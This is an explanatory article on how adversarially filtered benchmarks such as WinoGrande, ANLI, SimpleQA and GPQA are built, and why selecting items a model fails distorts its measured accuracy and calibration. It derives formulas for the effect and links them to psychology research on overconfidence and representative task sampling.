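# How adversarially filtered benchmarks distort measured calibration and capability of AI models

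## What is an adversarially filtered benchmark, and what does calibration mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems to compare them with each other and with earlier systems. Each item in a benchmark consists of a task and its accepted answer, and the answer key is the list of accepted answers. The task can be a trivia question, a photograph to label, or a bug to fix in a program. Accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right.

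Benchmark builders usually begin with a pool, meaning all the candidate items they have before they discard any for being too easy. If they draw from the pool at random, they get a representative sample, and a system's accuracy on the sample estimates its accuracy on the whole pool. Any other rule for choosing items gives a selected sample. Adversarial filtering is one such rule, in which the builders keep an item, or pay someone to write it, because a chosen model (the adversary model) fails it. Some benchmarks use a group of people instead of a model.

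The natural task distribution is the set of tasks that a system is given in some stated real use, each counted as often as it occurs. For a pharmacy's chatbot, it might consist mostly of questions about opening hours and repeat prescriptions, with a few about dangerous combinations of drugs. A benchmark's pool of candidate questions can be close to this distribution or far from it, even before filtering. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes how the builders of FACTS Parametric, a test of factual recall from December 2025, first collected questions that many users had shown an interest in, and then kept only those that stayed hard for models. This raises the question of what a score on the filtered questions shows about performance on the original ones. The question applies to calibration as well as capability, because researchers use filtered benchmarks to measure how well models judge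 their own knowledge as well as how much they know.

### Confidence and calibration

The second measurement needs the model's stated confidence as well as its answer. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a person or model gives for an answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) obtained it by asking models for a best guess and a confidence as a percentage. The paper also measured confidence indirectly, by asking a model the same question 100 times and taking the frequency of its most common answer as a sign of the model's confidence.

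A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be right. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. One that guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, though its answers are useless.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and uses three levels of confidence.

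| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 points too high |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 50 points too low |

The simplest summary is the overconfidence score, which Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, borrow from psychology:

overconfidence score = mean stated confidence − accuracy

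Mean confidence here is (4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.74, and accuracy is 7/10, so the score is 0.74 − 0.70 = 0.04, or four percentage points. A negative score means underconfidence.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at the groups separately. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. With n_m answers in bin m and N answers in all:

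ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

For the ten answers that is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.24.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_m / N) × (acc_m − conf_m)² )

This comes to √(0.4 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.20² + 0.2 × 0.50²) = √0.075, or about 0.27.

The same ten answers give an overconfidence score of 4 points, an ECE of 24 and an RMS calibration error of 27. The overconfidence score is small because underconfidence on the two hesitant answers, both right, offsets most of the overconfidence on the other eight. Gaps in different bins can't offset each other in the ECE, and the RMS error also gives extra weight to the one large gap. With the same bins, the RMS error is always at least as large as the ECE, and the ECE is at least as large as the absolute value of the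 overconfidence score. All three are equal in size only when every bin has the same gap in the same direction.

Neither ECE nor RMS error has a sign, so an error of 30% could mean the model was overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately. Both errors also depend on the bins. Merging the 50% and 70% groups in the table lowers the ECE from 0.24 to 0.08 without changing any answers. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, while Wei and colleagues use fifteen. Small bins also add error. Four answers can be 75% or 100% right but not 90%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap in the first row.

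### Why builders turned to filtering

Older benchmarks became too easy for AI models. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) estimates that machines took about 15 years to approach human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to surpass it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018, became too easy much sooner. Google's language model BERT appeared the same year, and by 2019 researchers had extended GLUE into a harder version, SuperGLUE. Models then surpassed the human baseline on SuperGLUE too, which *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) says left little room to measure further improvement.

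This is usually called saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest level observed. The paper measures the first condition with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model divided by the standard error of that gap. When the gap is small relative to its standard error, the index is near 1. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more and 14 scored 0.9 or more. These counts depend on how the index treats benchmark size. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, it treats a test of n items as if it had only √n. With the full n, just 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the paper's five saturation bands, though their order changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between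 the two rankings.

Besides wanting headroom, builders suspected that models were passing tests by using shortcuts. The standard example is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that RoBERTa, a stronger successor of BERT, chose the right label 72.0% of the time when given only the second sentence of each pair in SNLI, a large NLI dataset from 2015. Chance is about a third, and the task can't be done properly without both sentences. RoBERTabeat chance because the people who wrote the sentences had verbal habits that gave the label away. The builders reasoned that a benchmark without such items would give lower and truer scores.

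### Filtering a dataset that already exists

The best-known filter is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a test of common sense in which each item is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. For example, an item might say that Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school, with Robert and Samuel as the candidates. Crowd workers wrote the sentences, and AFLite then filtered the roughly 53,000 that had passed a check by other workers.

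1. The builders set aside 6,000 items, trained RoBERTa further on these, and discarded them. The tuned model converted each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. They drew 10,000 of these items at random and trained a weak classifier on them, a plain logistic regression that predicts the correct option from the embedding. The classifier then predicted the answers to all the items outside the draw. They did this 64 times with fresh draws.
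3. Each item received a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right. At the start an item falls outside the draw in about 50 of the 64 runs, so 45 correct predictions would give it 0.90.
4. They removed the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores were 0.75 or more.
5. They went back to step 2 with what was left, and stopped once a round turned up fewer than 500 items to remove.

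The result was a set of 12,282 items. AFLite removes an item when simple classifiers can predict its answer from the adversary model's representation of it. The model itself never takes the test in the ordinary way, and an item that the classifiers get right 70% of the time stays in, so "failed by a model" describes the remaining items only loosely.

Some of the items AFLite removed do seem to contain shortcuts. In one discarded pair of sentences, a monkey plays with the balls and ignores the blocks because it found "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A model need only match the pleasant word to the favoured toy. Before filtering, items whose answer was the first option were visibly separate in the embeddings from those whose answer was the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the two groups, fell from 2.53 to 0.12 after AFLite,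 while removing items at random left it at 2.51.

Le Bras and colleagues then gave the method a general justification and ran it on other datasets. On SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Filtering had also shrunk the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000, but a random cut to the same size lowered accuracy by only about four points, so most of the fall came from which items remained. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. This suggests, as Le Bras and colleagues concede, that the filter may have removed items that were easy without giveaways, along with those that had them. AFLite can't distinguish the two because it measures only how predictable the answer is.

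When WinoGrande was released, people scored 94.0% on it and the best model scored 79.1%. Models have since closed most of that gap. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports a top leaderboard score of 91.2%, though it argues that common-sense reasoning had made little progress. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, at 87.5%.

The name "adversarial filtering" comes from a slightly older procedure that filters the wrong answers instead of the questions. To build *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) took captions from videos and asked what happens next. The right answer was the true next caption, and a language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption. In each round, they trained a group of classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from machine-written ones by stylistic clues such as length and word choice. In the rest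 of the data, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers had spotted with others that fooled them. Over many rounds, the classifiers' accuracy fell almost to chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings, and the finished set had 113,000 questions. People scored 88% and the best models under 60%.

The lead did not last, because BERT soon reached 86%. To find out how, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, hid the caption from BERT and left only the four endings. BERT still scored 74.8%, and it scored 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. Guessing would score 25%. The machine-written endings contained patterns that the old classifiers had missed and BERT could learn. So the researchers repeated the filtering with a better text generator, BERT as the adversary model, and how-to articles from WikiHow alongside the video captions. Some of the endings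 that fooled BERT now fooled people too. Human accuracy on the video captions was at first only 60%, and it reached 94% after several rounds of replacing endings that workers had found realistic. HellaSwag was therefore filtered both to make it harder for the model and to make it easier for people. The final benchmark had 70,000 items, on which people scored 95.6% and the largest BERT scored 47.3%. These results are from 2019 and don't show how current models perform.

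### Writing items against a live model

A filter can only choose among existing items. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), Nie and colleagues instead had people write new ones while the adversary model was running. The benchmark uses the inference task described above. A paid crowd worker saw a short passage and a target label, and wrote a sentence that fitted the label but might mislead the model. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage, but the model labelled the sentence as neither following from nor contradicting it. Workers saw the model's probabilities immediately and kept trying until it answered incorrectly or they reached the limit of five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each successful item,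 and a third broke ties.

There were three rounds, each with a stronger adversary model that had trained on the items from the rounds before.

| Round | Adversary model | Passages | Verified model errors, as a share of all sentences written | Adversary's accuracy on that round's test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 0% |
| 2 | several versions of RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 19.3% |
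| 3 | several versions of RoBERTa, with more training | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to texts | 8.6% | 20.4% |

The last column follows from the rule that the test sets, unlike the training data, could include only confirmed model errors. Round 1 used a single adversary, BERT, so its score on that round's test set was certain to be zero. The same BERT scored 91.3% on the SNLI test set, and its labels had matched the workers' intended labels on about 70% of the sentences they wrote to trick it. The later rounds used a randomly chosen version of RoBERTa at each turn, so the score could exceed zero, but it stayed well below the 33% expected from guessing. Training on all three rounds helped, but the best model at the time, XLNet, still reached only 55.1% on the combined test.

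### Screening questions against several models

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 4,326 short factual questions with one indisputable answer each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. The paper by Wei and colleagues describes it as "adversarially collected against GPT-4 responses". The person writing a question marked the responses of four OpenAI models as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and could keep the question if at least one was incorrect, even if the other three were correct. Otherwise, the writer had to start on a new question. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the builders replaced one of them with the older GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier, so that the test could also be used to compare weaker models.

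A question that three out of four models answered correctly could therefore pass. If each model had an independent 90% chance of answering a question correctly and otherwise answered wrongly, the question would have about a 34% chance of passing (1 − 0.9⁴). A second person then answered every question that passed, without seeing the first answer, and the builders dropped the question if the two answers disagreed.

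When SimpleQA launched, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of its questions correctly and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 42.7%. OpenAI worried that it might have made a test that was hard only for its own models. It took the 28.9% score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a sign that the test was hard for other models too, though Claude also declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also used SimpleQA to test calibration from the start. It plotted models' stated confidence against their accuracy and concluded that they "consistently overstate their confidence".

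A year later, in *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions to remove wrong answers, duplicates and overrepresented topics (119 of the original questions asked when a Colombian municipality was founded). They also filtered for difficulty again. Where several questions shared a source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0 before they began to reconcile conflicting sources and 58.4 after they had corrected or removed the faulty items. (The score is an F1, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over the attempted ones.) To restore the headroom lost in cleaning, they then discarded 73 questions that all the leading models could answer, and the score fell to 55.6. By December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported accuracies on the verified set of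 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Screening against models has spread to other kinds of material, including the 2,500 expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam; TruthfulQA's questions, which invite popular misconceptions; and the photographs in ImageNet-A, which an image classifier mislabels.

### Selecting on human failure

GPQA, the "Google-proof" question set, uses people instead of a model as the adversary. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions. Other specialists then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web with no time limit. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the outsiders averaged more than half an hour per question and got 34% right, while the experts got 65% right, or 74% excluding questions where they later recognised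 their own mistake.

Most published scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question is included if both expert validators answered it correctly and, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, no more than one of three non-experts did. The selection does not use any model's answers. The 65% and 34% figures describe the larger set, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists them beside the subset.

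GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, compared with 25% for guessing. On September 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the list kept by Vals AI, a company that tests models, with 95.45%, and the fifth-place model had 93.94%. Artificial Analysis has since put GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. For the Vals AI scores, the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues is 0.97 with their damped item count and 0.64 with the full 198 items. With either count, the gap between first and fifth place is within the noise. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

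## Why does keeping only failed items make a calibrated model look overconfident?

Suppose a model is calibrated on a pool of questions, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A benchmark builder runs the model on the pool once, discards the questions it answers correctly and publishes the rest. If someone then tests the same model on the published set, its confidence in each answer will be about the same as before, since neither the model nor the questions have changed, but its accuracy will usually be lower and can be zero.

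### One failed attempt

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer an item correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Let p be the probability that the model answers an item correctly on one attempt. Calibration requires p to average c over all the items in the pool to which the model assigns confidence c, but p can be higher or lower than c for individual items.

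The builder gives the model one attempt at each item and keeps the items it fails. The later test is a fresh attempt at each kept item, with the same p as the first attempt but otherwise independent of it.

1. An item fails the screening with probability 1 − p. The average of 1 − p is 1 − c, so this is the share of items the builder keeps.
2. An item ends up as a correct answer on the published benchmark if the model first fails it and then gets it right, which has probability p(1 − p).
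3. The average of p(1 − p) is c minus the average of p². The average of p² is c² + Var(p|c), where Var(p|c) is the variance of p among items with confidence c. That leaves c(1 − c) − Var(p|c).
4. Dividing this by the share kept, 1 − c, gives the accuracy on the kept items:

accuracy among kept items = c − Var(p|c) / (1 − c)

The model still states confidence c, so its overconfidence score on these items is Var(p|c) / (1 − c). A variance can't be negative, so this kind of filtering can make a calibrated model look overconfident but never underconfident.

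Here are three pools in which the model states 80% confidence on every item and is right on 80% of them.

| Success probabilities in the pool | Variance of p | Accuracy among kept items | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item has p = 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Half have p = 1, half have p = 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 20 points |
| 80% have p = 1, 20% have p = 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 80 points |

The builder keeps a fifth of the items in each case, and no calibration test on the full pool could distinguish the three models. If every item has p = 0.8, failures are due to chance, so the model still succeeds 80% of the time when it retries the items it failed. If half the items are certain successes, the screening removes all of those and leaves only items with p = 0.6. If the model always succeeds or always fails on a given item, the screening keeps exactly the items it always fails. The distortion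 therefore depends on how much the model's chance of success varies among items with the same stated confidence. BERT's score of 0% on the first round of Adversarial NLI is an example of the last case, because BERT gives the same label every time it reads the same pair of sentences.

The filter keeps a fraction 1 − c of the items at confidence c, and the average overconfidence on those items is Var(p|c) / (1 − c). The product of the two is Var(p|c), so the overconfidence score of the full kept set is the average of Var(p|c) over the pool, divided by the fraction of the pool that was kept, which is the model's error rate. An average variance of 0.01 produces 2.5 points of overconfidence in a model that is wrong 40% of the time, and 20 points in one that is wrong 5% of the time. Better models are more exposed to the effect because their failures are a smaller and less typical part of their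 answers.

### How much do items with the same confidence differ?

*Beyond calibration* (2022) defines the "grouping loss" of a classifier. Under the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome), this loss is the variance of the true probability among cases with the same confidence. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the idea to language models, and points out that answers more likely to be right than the model's stated confidence can cancel out less likely ones in a calibration plot.

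Repeated runs give an idea of the size of the variation. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the 14 models with consistent settings, the correlation between two runs on the same problem had a median of 0.74 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. This correlation is the variance of p divided by its largest possible value, c(1 − c), so the formula above becomes

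accuracy among kept items = c × (1 − correlation between runs)

If we use each model's overall accuracy as c, one round of filtering would lower Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 81% to about 34%, GPT-4.1's from 60% to about 13%, and Qwen-Turbo's from 35% to about 2%.

These estimates assume the model reports the same confidence on all 99 problems. If it reports higher confidence on easier problems, the problems at each confidence level vary less in difficulty, so filtering would make the model look less overconfident than the estimates suggest. How much less depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, tested 33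 models on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and found values from 0.50 to 0.81. On SimpleQA, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports only 0.51 to 0.56 for two of Google's Gemma models.

A low AUROC doesn't prove that items differ, since a model that was right or wrong purely by luck would also score 0.5. But if outcomes are as stable from run to run as they were on the programming problems, luck explains little, and most of the variation must come from differences between items. Outcomes aren't always that stable. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) ran GPT-5.1 four times on 200 questions that call for a scientific simulator. The model was always right on 42, always wrong on 40, and inconsistent on the other 118. A single failure on these questions is weaker evidence about the item, so filtering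 on it would distort measured calibration less.

### Several failed attempts

Some builders demand more than one failure. An item with success probability p fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the same reasoning gives

accuracy after k failures = average of p(1 − p)^k / average of (1 − p)^k

where both averages run over the items with confidence c. For k = 1 this is the earlier formula. Extra rounds make no difference to the three pools in the table, since a single failure already leaves items that all have the same p. They matter if the survivors still differ. If half the items have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.7, accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.75 after one failure and to 0.71 after three. It can't go below 0.70, the lowest success probability in the group.

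Real success probabilities are usually more spread out than that. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the Beta(c, 1 − c) distribution fits the success rates of individual items well, where c is the model's mean accuracy. The distribution is U-shaped for middling accuracies, with most items near 0 or 1, and its variance is half the maximum possible for that mean. Under this distribution, a model's expected accuracy on items it has failed k times is c / (k + 1). A model that starts at 80% drops to 40% after one failure, 27% after two and 20% after three.

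SimpleQA used a looser rule, which kept a question if at least one of four responses was incorrect. If all four responses had come from a single model with 80% accuracy and this distribution, the rule would have kept 36% of the questions, and the model would have answered 52% of those correctly on a fresh attempt. SimpleQA actually used four different models, which requires a different formula.

### When another model does the screening

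Most people who look up a benchmark score are interested in a model that wasn't used to filter the benchmark. Let a be the adversary model's accuracy on the items where the tested model has confidence c. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and Cov is the covariance of the two models' scores on these items.

The builder keeps a share 1 − a. Both models are right on a share ac + Cov, by the definition of covariance. The tested model is therefore right where the adversary is wrong on a share c − ac − Cov, which is c(1 − a) − Cov. Dividing by the share kept gives

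accuracy among kept items = c − Cov / (1 − a)

If both models are right 80% of the time, each score has a variance of 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 0.08, and the tested model's accuracy on the kept items is 0.8 − 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4, while its stated confidence would still be 80%. The first formula is a special case of this one, because two independent attempts by the same model have a covariance of Var(p|c).

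*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) reports results for a Phi model and a DeepSeek model on 5,761 items: both were right on 2,167, both were wrong on 1,436, only Phi was right on 1,086, and only DeepSeek was right on 1,072. DeepSeek was right on 56% of all items but only 43% of the items Phi missed. The correlation between the two models' correctness is a modest 0.24.

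When the two models are equally accurate, the result simplifies to c × (1 − correlation). At the same correlation, a stronger adversary lowers the tested model's accuracy more. Suppose the tested model has 80% accuracy and the correlation is 0.3. An adversary that is right half the time would lower the tested model's accuracy on the kept items to 68%, and one that is right 95% of the time would lower it to 28%. If the covariance is zero, the tested model is as accurate on the kept items as on the pool. If it is negative, the model is more accurate on the kept items and looks underconfident.

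### Do language models fail on the same items?

Recent measurements put the correlation between models' errors well above zero, at least for models of similar strength. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 natural language inference items and took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. The average correlations on two other datasets were 0.35 and 0.33. On programming tasks, *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average of 0.41, with 0.29 for predicting a program's input and 0.52 for LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems. Wang's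 rule of thumb is that the difference between two models' scores on an item varies about as much as one model's score does, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 for equally accurate models.

The choice of adversary can matter more than whether the benchmark is filtered at all, because the strongest models may share more errors with each other than with weaker models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). By the formula, a model like these would get only about 40% right on the items that another one missed. Pairs of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had a correlation of 0.07, so filtering against the small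 model would lower the frontier model's accuracy by only about three points.

A weaker model can also fail nearly all the tasks that a stronger one fails. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine recent models on 341 tasks of translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a proof-checking language. All nine solved 129 tasks and none solved 59. For the median pair, the weaker model solved only two tasks that the stronger one missed. On a benchmark made only of the stronger model's failures, the weaker one would have scored about 3% at most. The stronger model could still have solved many of the tasks that the weaker one failed.

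Other studies measure how often models that miss the same question also give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a four-option question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for wrong options that nearly every model tends to choose, and found that the excess agreement among 38 models was then only about 0.09 to 0.17, where the maximum is 1. This lower figure isn't evidence that filtering is harmless, because those widely chosen options are one reason models fail the same items, and a filter treats an item the same way whichever wrong answer the adversary gave.

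The causes of shared failure are hard to separate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of numerical estimates, lists similar training text, properties of the questions and mistakes in the answer key. Its audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing these changed the average error too little for them to be the main source.

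These correlations mostly come from whole sets of items, while the formula needs the covariance among items with the same stated confidence. Cacioli's data come closer to showing the effect on calibration. Claude Opus 4.1 missed 80 MMLU questions with a stated confidence of at least 70%. Its successor, Opus 4.5, answered 35% of these correctly and, going by the averages Cacioli reports, stated a mean confidence of about 80%. It was therefore overconfident by about 45 points on these questions, although it made only 66 errors at 70% confidence or higher in the paper's comparison with Opus 4.7 on the same test. The selection was harsher than ordinary filtering because it picked errors that the older model had made confidently. In the same data, Gemma 4 31B correctly answered 83% of the questions that Gemma 3 27B had confidently missed, so filtering with a much weaker predecessor again had a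 mild effect.

### Choosing a hard subject instead

A builder can also make a benchmark hard by choosing a difficult subject, such as medieval land law, without looking at any model's answers. Accuracy will fall, but the model can lower its confidence to match because the questions reveal the subject. If it gets 45% of these questions right and reports 45% confidence, it is as well calibrated as on general questions, though less accurate.

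*Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi et al., 2026) gives the general condition. A calibrated score stays calibrated after selection if, among cases with the same score, selection has zero covariance with the outcome. This holds when selection depends only on the score, or on information the score already fully accounts for. It fails when selection depends on further information about the outcome, and a benchmark builder who has seen the model get a question wrong has a great deal of it. The paper's example is a Microsoft advertising model that scored how relevant an advertisement was to a search. Its average calibration error was below 2 percentage points when it produced the scores and about 8 points after later filters had removed some of the advertisements, although the model itself had not changed. Almost all of the increase came from differences between advertisements with similar scores,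 the same mechanism as in the first formula.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) uses a simulation to compare selecting cases by their visible features with selecting them by outcome. A perfectly calibrated model of patient risk remained calibrated when the researchers selected hard cases by their features, though fewer cases had predictions near 0 or 1. When they instead favoured patients with negative outcomes, the same model appeared to overpredict risk.

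Choosing benchmark questions by subject leaves a model's calibration unchanged only if the model adjusts its confidence to the subject. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) points out that a model stays calibrated under a new mix of inputs if it has learned the true relation between inputs and outcomes, but real models have learned it only in part. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on both history and chemistry questions, and gets 90% of the history questions and 70% of the chemistry questions right. It is calibrated on an equal mix of the two but overconfident by 10 points on a chemistry benchmark. Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the hard-easy effect, which Merkle proved arises under very broad conditions. A chemist using the model would run into this overconfidence at work, whereas no user can decide in advance to ask only the questions the model will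 get wrong.

Choosing questions with surprising answers can also make a calibrated model look overconfident, even if the writer never runs a model. To find questions where the obvious answer is wrong, the writer has to consult the correct answers. Like filtering on failure, this selects questions using information about the outcome that the model doesn't have.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the model was calibrated on the pool. If its accuracy at stated confidence c was m instead, then m replaces c in the calculation, and the original calibration error adds to the error from filtering. A model whose stated confidence is 80%, with 70% accuracy and a variance of 0.04, is overconfident by 10 points before filtering and by about 23 points afterwards. The benchmark score alone isn't enough to work out how much of the 23 points existed before filtering.

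They also assume that the two attempts are independent, with the same p, which depends on the sampling settings. Wang found that on one coding test, differences between items outweighed randomness between attempts at a low temperature (which makes a model's output less random), but the reverse was true at a high one. The lower the temperature, the closer a model comes to the last row of the table, where accuracy on its own failures is zero. If the company has updated the model since the screening, the two-model formula applies instead.

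A model's stated confidence may also vary between attempts. It might report 90% when it happens to reach the right answer and 50% when it doesn't. Its average confidence on the kept items would then fall along with its accuracy, and the formula, which holds c fixed for each item, would overstate how overconfident filtering makes the model look. Items with wrong answer keys have the opposite effect, because even a very capable model is almost never marked correct on them, so they remain after nearly any number of screenings.

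## What happened to human overconfidence when questions were sampled at random?

Psychologists ran into this selection problem long before anyone filtered a benchmark against a language model. In the 1970s and 1980s, they gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two answers, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. The volunteers chose an answer and stated their confidence in it, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. They were usually overconfident. Hoffrage and Hertwig report in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* that people are typically right about 80% of the time when they are 100% confident, and about 75% when 90% confident.

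Rewards, warnings and clearer instructions made little difference to overconfidence, so many psychologists blamed the way people think. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) suggested that people look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and disregard evidence against it. In the early 1990s, a few psychologists blamed the questions instead. They asked whether people would still be overconfident on a random sample of questions about a subject they knew.

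### Sampling tasks as well as people

The idea of sampling questions at random came from Egon Brunswik, who worked at Berkeley in the 1940s and accused other psychologists of a double standard. As Hertwig and Ortmann describe it in *The Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, psychologists chose their participants carefully so that they could generalise to other people, but they made up the tasks as they liked and generalised to other tasks anyway. Testing more people doesn't solve this, because if 1,000 people answer the same 50 questions, the results may still be peculiar to those questions.

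Brunswik's alternative was representative design. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes this as drawing tasks at random from people's environment, or constructing tasks that preserve its properties. The usual method, which Brunswik called systematic design, varies one or two features of a task and holds the others constant. He objected that features go together in everyday life and that people rely on this. An experiment that breaks up the usual combinations measures how well people manage without the clues they normally use.

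In Brunswik's own study of how people judge size, an experimenter stopped a student at random intervals during her ordinary day, on the street, on campus, at home or in the laboratory. Each time, she estimated the length that was most conspicuous to her, such as that of a second-floor window. Most of his colleagues ignored the approach or were hostile to it. Hoffrage and Hertwig note that Brunswik had no evidence that the choice of tasks changed a study's results, but research on overconfidence later provided some.

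### Where confidence might come from

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) proposed a theory of how people answer questions such as whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants.

1. They first try to answer from memory. If they recall that Bonn has more than 290,000 inhabitants and Heidelberg fewer than 200,000, they choose Bonn with 100% confidence.
2. If memory fails, they think of a class that includes both options, such as German cities, and look for a cue, meaning a fact about a city that tends to go with its size. They try the most reliable cue first and continue until one distinguishes between the two cities.
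3. They choose the city that this cue favours. Their confidence is the cue's validity, which is the share of such comparisons in which it gives the right answer.
4. If no cue helps, they guess and state 50%.

One cue to a city's size is whether it has a football team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. Gigerenzer and colleagues checked pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants for the 1988/89 season. When only one city had a team, it was the larger one 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience would state 91% confidence whenever they used the cue, and would be right on about 91% of a random sample of such pairs.

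Under this theory, people are well calibrated only if they have learned roughly how valid their cues are and the questions preserve those validities. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the first condition a bold assumption, though they cite research in which people were good at remembering how often things occur. They think the second condition is usually not met.

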